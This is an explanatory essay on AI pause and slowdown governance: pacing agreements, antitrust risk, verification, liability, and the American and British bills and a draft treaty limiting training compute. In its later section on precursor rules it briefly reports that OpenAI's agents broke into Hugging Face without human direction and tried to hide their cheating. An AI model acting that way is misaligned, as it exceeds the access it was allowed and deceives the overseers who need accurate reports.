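The second step is a private agreement between the companies. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering joining one, lists what such an agreement might restrict: the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. It might also set checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software unaided in more than a certain share of attempts would have to pass particular safety tests before its developer could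 train it further.

Rival chief executives answered within hours. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised, as Anthropic had, to let in evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither reply fully endorsed the plan. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed a variation of it. The only specific promise Anthropic and OpenAI made was to let in evaluators, which a company can do alone.

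On 29 September President Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, announced that several AI executives had signed an "accord", which Johnson described as a statement of principles containing voluntary commitments. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters to expect reviews of internal controls, efforts to detect faults in the technology, internal risk reviews and outside auditors. None of these measures would limit how fast a company builds. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). It was unclear how anyone would enforce it, and the only sanction Trump mentioned was that the executives' companies were "at stake" if something went wrong.

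By October the industry had a request for tools, an essay that several rivals had praised, and a voluntary code on auditing, but no agreed limits.

### Would a joint pause be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements between rivals to restrict output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without considering any excuse. A joint pause is in form an agreement among rivals to stop developing and releasing products, so Felstead thinks a court might well treat it as illegal per se.

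He tests this on the most developed proposal for a pause, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once they have dealt with the danger. Alaga and Schuett describe several versions:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little legal risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements.
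- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test still cuts another company's output.
- The companies commit to one another to pause. This is the riskiest version, because a court could see it as a plain restriction of output.

A stronger commitment carries more legal risk. To hold, a pause needs firm promises, a duty to notify, inspections and consequences for cheating, and each of these helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

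A court that applied the rule of reason might still reject safety as a justification. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' association defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead acknowledges that judges might be more lenient with AI companies, because the people at risk from a catastrophe are mostly not their customers. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by state attorneys general that a friendly federal government cannot stop.

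Amodei recognised the antitrust problem and wrote that Washington would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Current and former antitrust officials showed little support for the idea. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation together with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, thought existing laws could already deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of that division, said the law did not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security, so no exemption was needed. All four officials' remarks appear in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

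Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law. Chris Lehane, the company's chief lobbyist, said it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to discuss it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

Most of this disagreement comes from people discussing different activities. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could properly share technical information about cyberattacks, and AI companies can plausibly rely on similar reasoning to share reports of incidents, weaknesses in models and methods of defence. The same reasoning doesn't obviously cover a deal on how fast to build. Kanter thinks AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products, a view that gives no support to a joint pause. In November, the U.S. Chamber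 of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about a coordinated slowdown. Most of those it quoted opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One doubted that the 1978 decision leaves judges free to balance safety against competition, and another thought the developers' record showed the need for regulation in advance.

Guidance would help less than it seems to, because it binds only the agencies that issue it. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and some already have. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) in a federal court in California, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They wanted triple damages and an injunction. Their lawyers relied only on the executives' own statements and press reports, and argued that the companies had "proposed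 in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" an agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also cited Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. Without claiming that the fears about safety are fake, the plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

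The suit's weakness is that praise for an essay may not count as an agreement. Musk's three words do not restrain trade if they bind nobody. But that defence works only while the companies have not committed to anything, and every step towards a real pact would strengthen the plaintiffs' case.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in October AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. Felstead would prefer a statute obliging developers to stop when a model crossed a certain threshold. Developers would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear. He considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

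### Checking that rivals have stopped

The part of Amodei's plan that has progressed furthest is placing evaluators inside the companies. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and would check whether a company follows its stated practices. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators station inside large banks.

Cold War satellites could count missiles, but they could not have measured a rate of self-improvement. From outside, a data centre training its own successor looks just like one answering questions about recipes, as *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express puts it. Inspectors of this kind, who read the training logs and sit with the engineers, have a much better chance of telling the two apart. This makes checking easier among companies than among hostile states, at least if the companies want outsiders to check.

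The companies only partly want outside inspection. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the end of November they were letting evaluators in but giving them less access than they had promised, because even a company with nothing to hide about safety has trade secrets. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution complained that auditing remains voluntary and under the companies' control until they make firm, public commitments. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, which objects that such evaluators are too close to the company. An evaluator that depends on the company for that much money has a reason not to upset it.

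The companies would also have to agree on what to measure. A limit on computing power is easy to state, but a company could get round it by finding more efficient methods. Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable". In November he suggested tying limits to what a model can do instead, which relies on the kind of tests that Anthropic had found inconclusive or too slow in February.

Despite these problems, a company that sincerely wanted to prove it had paused could probably largely do so. It is easier to confirm that a company has stopped a large training run than that it is running one safely. Private verification seems workable for a total halt, harder for a limit on the speed of development, and useless if a firm refuses outside inspection.

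### The firms outside the room

Most American frontier companies are only a few months apart. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, found a shorter gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). He calculated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

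If the companies with the best closed models all stopped in January and the developers of Kimi kept up their pace, Kimi's developers would catch up around April and then take the lead. Members of the pact would want the right to leave once an outsider overtook them, so the pact would last about as long as their lead. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety work, which is four to eight times Raschka's three-month figure and at least as long as the longest lead Amodei himself estimates.

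The three-month figure may understate the lead, because Raschka compared benchmark scores for released models, and the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. Catching up may also be easier than leading, since a follower can copy methods and train on a better model's answers (distillation). If the leaders stopped, followers would have less to copy and might slow down. A model that matches today's best is also not a superintelligence. A pause that began well before models became dangerous could therefore survive a period in which other companies overtook its members, if the members were willing to tolerate it.

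The companies probably couldn't keep to a voluntary halt for long, because companies outside the agreement would take their customers. Not all of those outsiders are in China. Musk's company was missing from the July letter, though he praised the September essay. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, rejected the idea that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should write the rules. Admitting more companies would address his complaint about exclusivity, but each member would have more partners to check, and the agreement would look more like a cartel because it covered more of the market.

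### What would happen to a cheat?

A contract normally works because a court will make the party that breaks it pay. US courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so the companies could not rely on a court to enforce a pause that broke antitrust law. They would have to punish one another for violations, and the obvious way to do so is to start racing again.

The earlier example of four firms shows when an agreement without a law could work. As before, each firm gains $50 billion from racing, a catastrophe brings a $2 trillion loss, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent when all four race. If all four have stopped and one secretly restarts, it could earn $200 billion because it has no competitors. Assuming a single racer creates a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, its expected loss is $100 billion. Cheating therefore leaves the firm $100 billion better off than keeping its word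 if nobody notices.

If the others notice in time, they all restart. The cheat is then back in the four-way race, where it gains $50 billion and faces an expected loss of $200 billion. It ends up $150 billion worse off than if it had kept its word. With a chance *q* of being caught, cheating pays only if

(1 − *q*) × 100 > *q* × 150,

which means only if *q* is below 40 per cent. So these four firms could keep a bargain without any court, as long as their inspectors caught cheats in time nearly half the time or more. Good checking can stand in for a formal penalty.

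The result depends on the firms being afraid of the race. A firm that cares only about its own money wouldn't mind if everyone restarted, so the others would need a fine to deter it. If it had a one-in-two chance of being caught and expected to earn $200 billion by cheating, the fine would have to exceed $400 billion, even with the risk of catastrophe left out of the calculation. That is about three times the cash that Anthropic holds. Resuming the race also punishes the wrong people, because everyone else on Earth goes back to living with a 10 per cent risk that they never agreed to.

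Conditional promises such as Anthropic's are attempts to set up this kind of bargain in advance. They help, because a company that has publicly said it would stop if others did will find it harder to refuse when the others offer. But each company can make the promise sincerely and then wait for the rest, and if they all wait, nothing changes. Anthropic wrote in its own essay that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". It specified none of these in its promise, and said only what it "expected" to do.

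Hassabis's support for pacing has the same weakness. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after he had endorsed a version of Amodei's proposal. This broke no commitment, because no joint limit existed. His colleague Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that Google was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, which the proposal was meant to slow.

Anthropic eventually acted without waiting for the others. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. It also barred any new model that advances the frontier from working on later models for 14 days, except on safety. He presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Six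 weeks is about half of the three-month gap that Raschka measured, so the delay is a real sacrifice. It is still a good deal shorter than the time Amodei wants, since the same essay asked Congress to extend the 14 days to 60 to 90 days for everyone.

### Liability and insurance

Some critics think the companies don't need to agree on anything. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported that the subscribers suing over the slowdown say they also want safer AI, but call a pact a "shortcut" that replaces "individual accountability" with collective restraint. On this view, each company should answer for the harm it does, and fear of having to pay damages should make it careful. This needs no coordination, so rivals don't have to verify each other's compliance and there is no pact for an outsider to undermine. The weakness, as with Meta's settlement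 over harm to children, is that courts act late and can take only what a company owns.

Insurance would fix part of this by replacing a distant lawsuit with a yearly premium. If a company had a 2.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that did $10 trillion of damage to other people, full coverage would cost at least $250 billion. That is five times what the race is worth to a firm in the example, so the company would stop. But no insurer could pay out $10 trillion, so any real policy would have a ceiling. If the ceiling were $20 billion, the fair premium would be $500 million, or 1 per cent of what the race is worth, and the company would pay it and carry on.

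An insurer would also have to settle on the probability. Dean Ball's estimate of the risk is a thousandth of Evan Hubinger's, so a premium based on his estimate would be a thousandth as large. Insurers price house fires from long records, and no such record exists for this risk. They could price smaller accidents much better, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, because the damage is limited and more cases will follow. Insurers might then require better containment as a condition of cover, which would be useful but wouldn't stop anybody from building a more capable system.

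Amodei wants to keep liability but argues that it is not enough. He says that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued, and that the right to sue should not replace the law. Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that "the incentives do not line up".

### What a state could add

In September Amodei hoped that voluntary work could run alongside legislation. In November he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". He wanted compulsory rules like those for aircraft and medicines, because one company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

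Unlike a contract, a law can bind a company that doesn't want to join. Inspectors with legal powers can stay even when a company wants them to leave. A regulator can block a training run before it starts, whereas the other parties to a pact could only resume racing or sue for money. A company that stops because the law requires it is also not conspiring with its rivals. The most reckless firms would buy insurance only if a law made them.

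The US government has shown that it can act quickly. In the summer of 2026, under export controls, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. No agreement between the companies had achieved as much. But these measures restricted customers' access to existing models, whereas a halt to the race would have to stop companies from training new ones. An American law also would not bind Chinese developers, who are three months behind, and it could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

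## What would a government have to do to halt the race?

To halt the race, a law would have to stop companies from training more capable models. Legislators and campaigners have written several texts that would do this, the most detailed being a bill in the US Congress, a bill in the British Parliament and a draft treaty. All three cover systems well below superintelligence, on the grounds that it would be too late to prosecute a company once it had built a superintelligence. They differ on what exactly to forbid.

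### The American bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules.

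After the pause, the bill would require a company to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and to get the department's approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

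The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Anyone who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that dissolves the company and cancels its charter. The government would also have to seek treaties against superintelligence and use export controls to prevent its development abroad.

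Sanders argues that the bill only holds companies to what they once promised. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from his Senate office, Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development" and OpenAI said that it would "halt further development" if a system became too dangerous for their safeguards. Anthropic made a similar pledge in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026.

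Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety division, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, but Trump could still veto it, and in September he told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Some AI safety campaigners also have doubts. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

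### The British bill

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. ControlAI drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). It is a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The same day, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support the bill, though ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against threats to national security.

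The draft that ControlAI published in May, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, makes no comparison with human intelligence. Under it, a superintelligence is an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Developing one on purpose would be a crime, and so would recklessly risking it. The draft also covers three kinds of precursor:

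- Resources, meaning the measurable inputs to AI development. The minister would have to include computing power. Large suppliers would keep a register of who uses their chips and report to the government.
- Skills that suggest a system is getting close. The draft names four: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. Each counts only if the AI can do it without meaningful human direction.
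- Accelerants, meaning research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The draft names one, automated AI research. Pursuing it on purpose would be a crime in itself.

An individual convicted of developing superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $6.8 billion, or roughly a seventh of the $50 billion that racing was worth to each firm in the earlier example. A rich company might treat that as a cost of doing business. The other penalties would be harder to absorb, because the court would also have to confiscate the models, code and hardware involved and normally destroy them, and could send the executives to prison.

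Inspectors could enter business premises and test a company's models without letting the company watch. If one of a company's systems was approaching a dangerous level of a precursor skill, the home secretary could order the company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no law. The government would also have to pursue a worldwide ban, and hold or co-host a ministerial meeting on it at least twice a year.

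The offences apply only where a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain. They would probably cover Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, even if it trained its models on chips in America. But a company could avoid them by moving its researchers abroad too. An article published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, proposes a British ban as the start of a coalition, because Britain cannot solve the problem alone.

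### The draft treaty

A treaty would close that escape route if enough countries joined. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it, and any other country could join. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore limits the computing power used in training, measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

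**Limits on training.** The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) operations. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would show them its code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² would not need approval. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models, many of which have been downloaded and can't be recalled.

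These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the frontier because improving methods keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships they already had.

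To let inspectors find the chips, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared site open to inspection within 120 days. (The H100 is a common AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Each government would supply a register of its chips, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Private owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models.

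The figure of 16 follows from the limits on training. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a hobbyist would struggle to break the ban with a small cluster. At the same speed, 100 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about four months, and 1,000 would reach it in 12 days. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could find a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A determined state could therefore probably cheat a little, but with 2025 methods it would only get a model weaker than ones that anyone can already download. To perform 10²⁶ operations, 1,000 chips would need more than three years.

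**Tracking new chips.** Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and members could not sell chips to countries outside the treaty.

Inspectors would need to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or running an existing one. They would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

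**Restricting research.** This is the most controversial part of the treaty. Historically, better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take only about 1.2 × 10²², and a developer could train it on 16 H100s in nine days without notifying anyone. To prevent this, the treaty would ban research that advances general AI or helps people evade inspection. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such work. Governments would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering.

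Treaty members would first respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or force. An executive council would run the treaty. At first its only members would be the United States and China, each with a veto.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it only after researchers have spent years successfully solving AI control problems and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence.

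They believed the plan would have worked if governments had adopted it in 2025, but warned that progress could make it obsolete. They worried most about AI that could do much of the work of AI research. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to control what people use it for as well as what they train, because it could keep finding better methods on permitted chips. Amodei argued in September 2026 that AI had already begun to help build its successors. If that help is now substantial, governments would need much more intrusive inspections than those in the draft.

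### Laws that would slow the race

Other proposals in Congress would supervise the race without halting it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

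The third, the SAFE AI Act, comes closest to pacing. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, put government evaluators inside the companies, as Amodei proposed, and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders without being told to. Most of this would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in the spring of 2027, the limits might arrive in late 2028. Leahy told Canadian senators that superintelligence could be as little as two years away.

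On paper, a government with the power to limit growth could halt it by setting the permitted rate at zero. But if officials did nothing, companies could carry on under the SAFE AI Act, whereas under the Sanders bill they would have to stop until the new department was ready. An administration that wanted to encourage superintelligence could comply fully with the SAFE AI Act without ever setting a limit, but under the Sanders bill it would first have to set up the department and write rules.

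Congress has also considered other approaches. A testing bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. That is 100 times the limit in the draft treaty. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders proposed in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. The ban would be easy to enforce because building sites are visible, but companies could still train new models in existing data centres.

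### Would a 2026 model already be illegal?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day that Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban, and the company's president said the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar issued that day, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. If OpenAI's president was right, GPT-6 Astra already matched people across a broad range of tasks, and the bill would have made it illegal.

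By 23 September the sponsors had changed the wording so that an AI no longer counted as superintelligence just by matching human performance. In the release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted, it has to exceed human performance "across most domains" or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

Suppose a model in 2026 beats experts at mathematics and programming, does about as well as an ordinary professional at several other kinds of work, and does badly at the rest. The proposals would treat it very differently.

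| Proposal | What it forbids | Is this model illegal? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| US bill, 3 September | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks | Probably |
| US bill, 23 September | AI that exceeds people across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | It depends on how officials count domains |
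| British draft | AI that could seriously damage national security by defeating the state's own forces | Probably not, but improving its hacking could be a crime |
| Draft treaty | Training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations | Training it would be, but running an existing copy would not |

Whether a model beats people in most domains depends on how officials divide the domains. If they list 20 and the model wins in eight, including mathematics and programming, it is legal because eight is less than half. If they instead split mathematics and programming into five subfields each, and the model wins in all of them, the same model leads in 16 domains out of 28 and becomes illegal. The officials would also have to decide whether "human" performance means that of an average person or of the best specialist, which could change the answer in nearly every domain. Pinker's objection that intelligence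 isn't a single quantity carries weight here, whether or not it is a good argument against the danger.

The second half of the new definition avoids this problem, because officials don't need to count domains to ask whether an AI could overthrow a government. But nobody can safely run that test either. Officials would have to infer the answer from smaller tests, such as how well a model hacks or designs pathogens, and a model that was bad at most other things might still be dangerous enough to meet this part of the definition.

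The British draft has a similar difficulty, and Sobel has used more than one definition. His earlier amendment, reproduced in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covers systems that can compromise national security, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Lord Hunt, asking a question in the House of Lords in January 2026, was told that the definition of superintelligence was a matter of "ongoing debate".

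The precursor rules would probably matter more than the definitions of superintelligence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without human direction, which looks very much like the hacking skill in the British draft. That draft would make it a crime to set out to make the model materially better at hacking, but it would not force OpenAI to delete the model. The American bill could be harsher, because it bans systems that can deceive humans, and Axios noted that the July agents tried to hide their cheating. Many ordinary chatbots can also deceive people if asked to, so a regulator who applied that wording literally would have to ban nearly all of them.

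Dean Ball predicted in his debate with Tegmark that a ban would hit the model two versions after the current one. The original wording of the Sanders bill arguably outlawed the current model. Its sponsors revised the definition within three weeks, which shows that bad definitions can be corrected, but the new one has problems of its own.

Tegmark's alternative is a licence that companies earn by convincing independent experts. A licensing law would still have to specify who must apply, and a limit on computing power is the clearest way anyone has found to do that. The law would also have to give the experts a standard they can apply. Anthropic found its own tests inconclusive, and a government's experts would often be equally unsure.

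Tegmark and Ball disagree about what should happen when a company can't prove that its system is safe. Under the kind of licence Tegmark proposes, the company couldn't build it. Ball thinks this would keep useful and harmless systems off the market, and he's right. Whether people accept that loss will depend on whether they put the danger nearer 10 per cent or a hundredth of a per cent. So a government can write a workable ban, but only one that also forbids many systems that aren't superintelligent.

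### What the public would give up

The sponsors of all three texts say that most of the benefits of AI would survive such a broad ban. Casar said his bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of possible "medical breakthroughs". Sobel argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that Britain could not safely use AI for growth unless it regulated the most advanced systems. He wanted to outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence and let specialised tools flourish. Under the draft treaty, officials could exempt self-driving cars and medical technology, even from the limit on training runs, and people could keep using the models they already have.

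Existing models are very capable. One proved the Riemann hypothesis, and companies and universities are nowhere near finished finding uses for them. But the line between a safe tool and a dangerous precursor is less clear than the sponsors suggest, and the British draft may cover some of the abilities customers most want. It requires precautions against any ability that might carry over into a precursor skill, and programming carries over into hacking. An AI that could run a profitable business by itself might count as able to acquire money. The list of dangerous technologies includes vehicles capable of causing physical harm, so a model that could design a car unaided might fall under it.

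A rough calculation shows how high the risk of catastrophe must be for a halt to save lives overall. Suppose, purely for illustration, that more capable AI would save a million lives a year, mostly through better medicine, and that a halt lasts for 20 years. If all of that benefit is lost, 20 million people die who would otherwise have been saved. A catastrophe that wiped out humanity would kill eight billion. If the halt removed the danger completely, it would save more lives than it lost, on average, as long as the risk was above 0.25 per cent. If specialised AI delivered half of the medical benefit anyway, that threshold would fall to 0.125 per cent. If the halt also removed only half of the danger, because some countries cheated or refused to join, the threshold would return to 0.25 per cent.

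Adjustments of this kind change the result by a factor of about two. Ball's and Hubinger's estimates of the risk are so far apart that they fall on opposite sides of the break-even point whichever adjustments one makes. So the reply that specialised AI would survive the ban can persuade someone whose estimate is near a quarter of a per cent, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone with a firm view.

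The length of the halt matters more, because over a century the loss in this example would be five times as great. The October 2025 statement and the draft treaty both set conditions for lifting the ban, but Sanders and Casar describe theirs as permanent. If scientists found a reliable way to control a superintelligence, Congress would have to repeal the law before anybody could use it.

### How much power the state would need

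To enforce a halt, a government has to know where the AI chips are and what they are being used for. Under the draft treaty, it would also track the work of thousands of scientists. Scher and colleagues admit that some of this could help an authoritarian government. They reply that the current course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence would leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They add that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans.

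Nuclear research is a fair precedent, although it is a much smaller field. The other reply depends on the race producing a superintelligence. Someone who agrees with Newport that the companies are chasing a fairy tale would see new surveillance powers with no benefit to offset them.

The powers could also grow. If the restrictions on research failed and algorithms kept improving at their usual rate, then after three years a cluster could do what 16 H100s do today with a twenty-seventh of the chips, or less than one H100. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to start checking the computers in people's homes, which Scher and colleagues think might be impossible and would certainly be wrong. Mainly for this reason, they reluctantly propose restricting research, which would mean monitoring a few thousand researchers rather than the whole population.

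The bills have some safeguards. Under the British draft, inspectors could not enter private homes and could use commercial information only to enforce the law, and the home secretary would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing an emergency order. But the home secretary could write many of the detailed rules by regulations that take effect unless Parliament objects, and a court could imprison someone for life for breaking a prohibition whose terms depend partly on those rules. A government would have many ways to use these powers against a company it disliked.

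The treaty would give the United States and China, one of which already monitors its own citizens closely, a veto over a technology that every country uses. Other members could speak at the council's meetings only if those two invited them, and countries that refused to join could not buy the chips. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a reflection of where power already lies, and neither government would be likely to sign without it, but it still asks a great deal of countries like India and France.

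### Who would gain from the rules

Large companies sometimes welcome regulation because they can afford to comply and small rivals can't. When the companies also come to control the regulator, this is called regulatory capture. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission was referring to this when he spoke of "moat-digging", a moat being whatever protects a business from competitors.

His remark was about letting the leading companies agree among themselves, and it applies less to a ban, because OpenAI can't dominate the market for a product that nobody may sell. The draft treaty's limits also fall hardest on the largest companies, which train models using far more than 10²⁴ operations, while a start-up could train a small model using fewer than 10²² without filing any paperwork.

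Licensing is more open to Ferguson's objection. Writing a plan for the Department of Artificial Intelligence would cost a small firm almost as much as a large one, and a firm with $100 billion can afford a much bigger legal team. The department would also take advice from AI experts, many of whom have worked, or might want to work, for the companies it would regulate. Drug regulation has both problems, and most people still prefer it to leaving drugs unregulated.

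A halt could also protect the incumbents, an effect that neither Ferguson nor the bills' sponsors have discussed. The draft treaty would let companies keep selling the models they had already trained, but would forbid anyone else to train an equal one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would keep the best products for as long as the halt lasted, which might be decades, without having to spend billions on replacing them. A long pause under the Sanders bill would have a similar effect. The companies' share prices would surely fall at first, because investors are paying for growth, but the companies would be left with a protected business and much lower costs.

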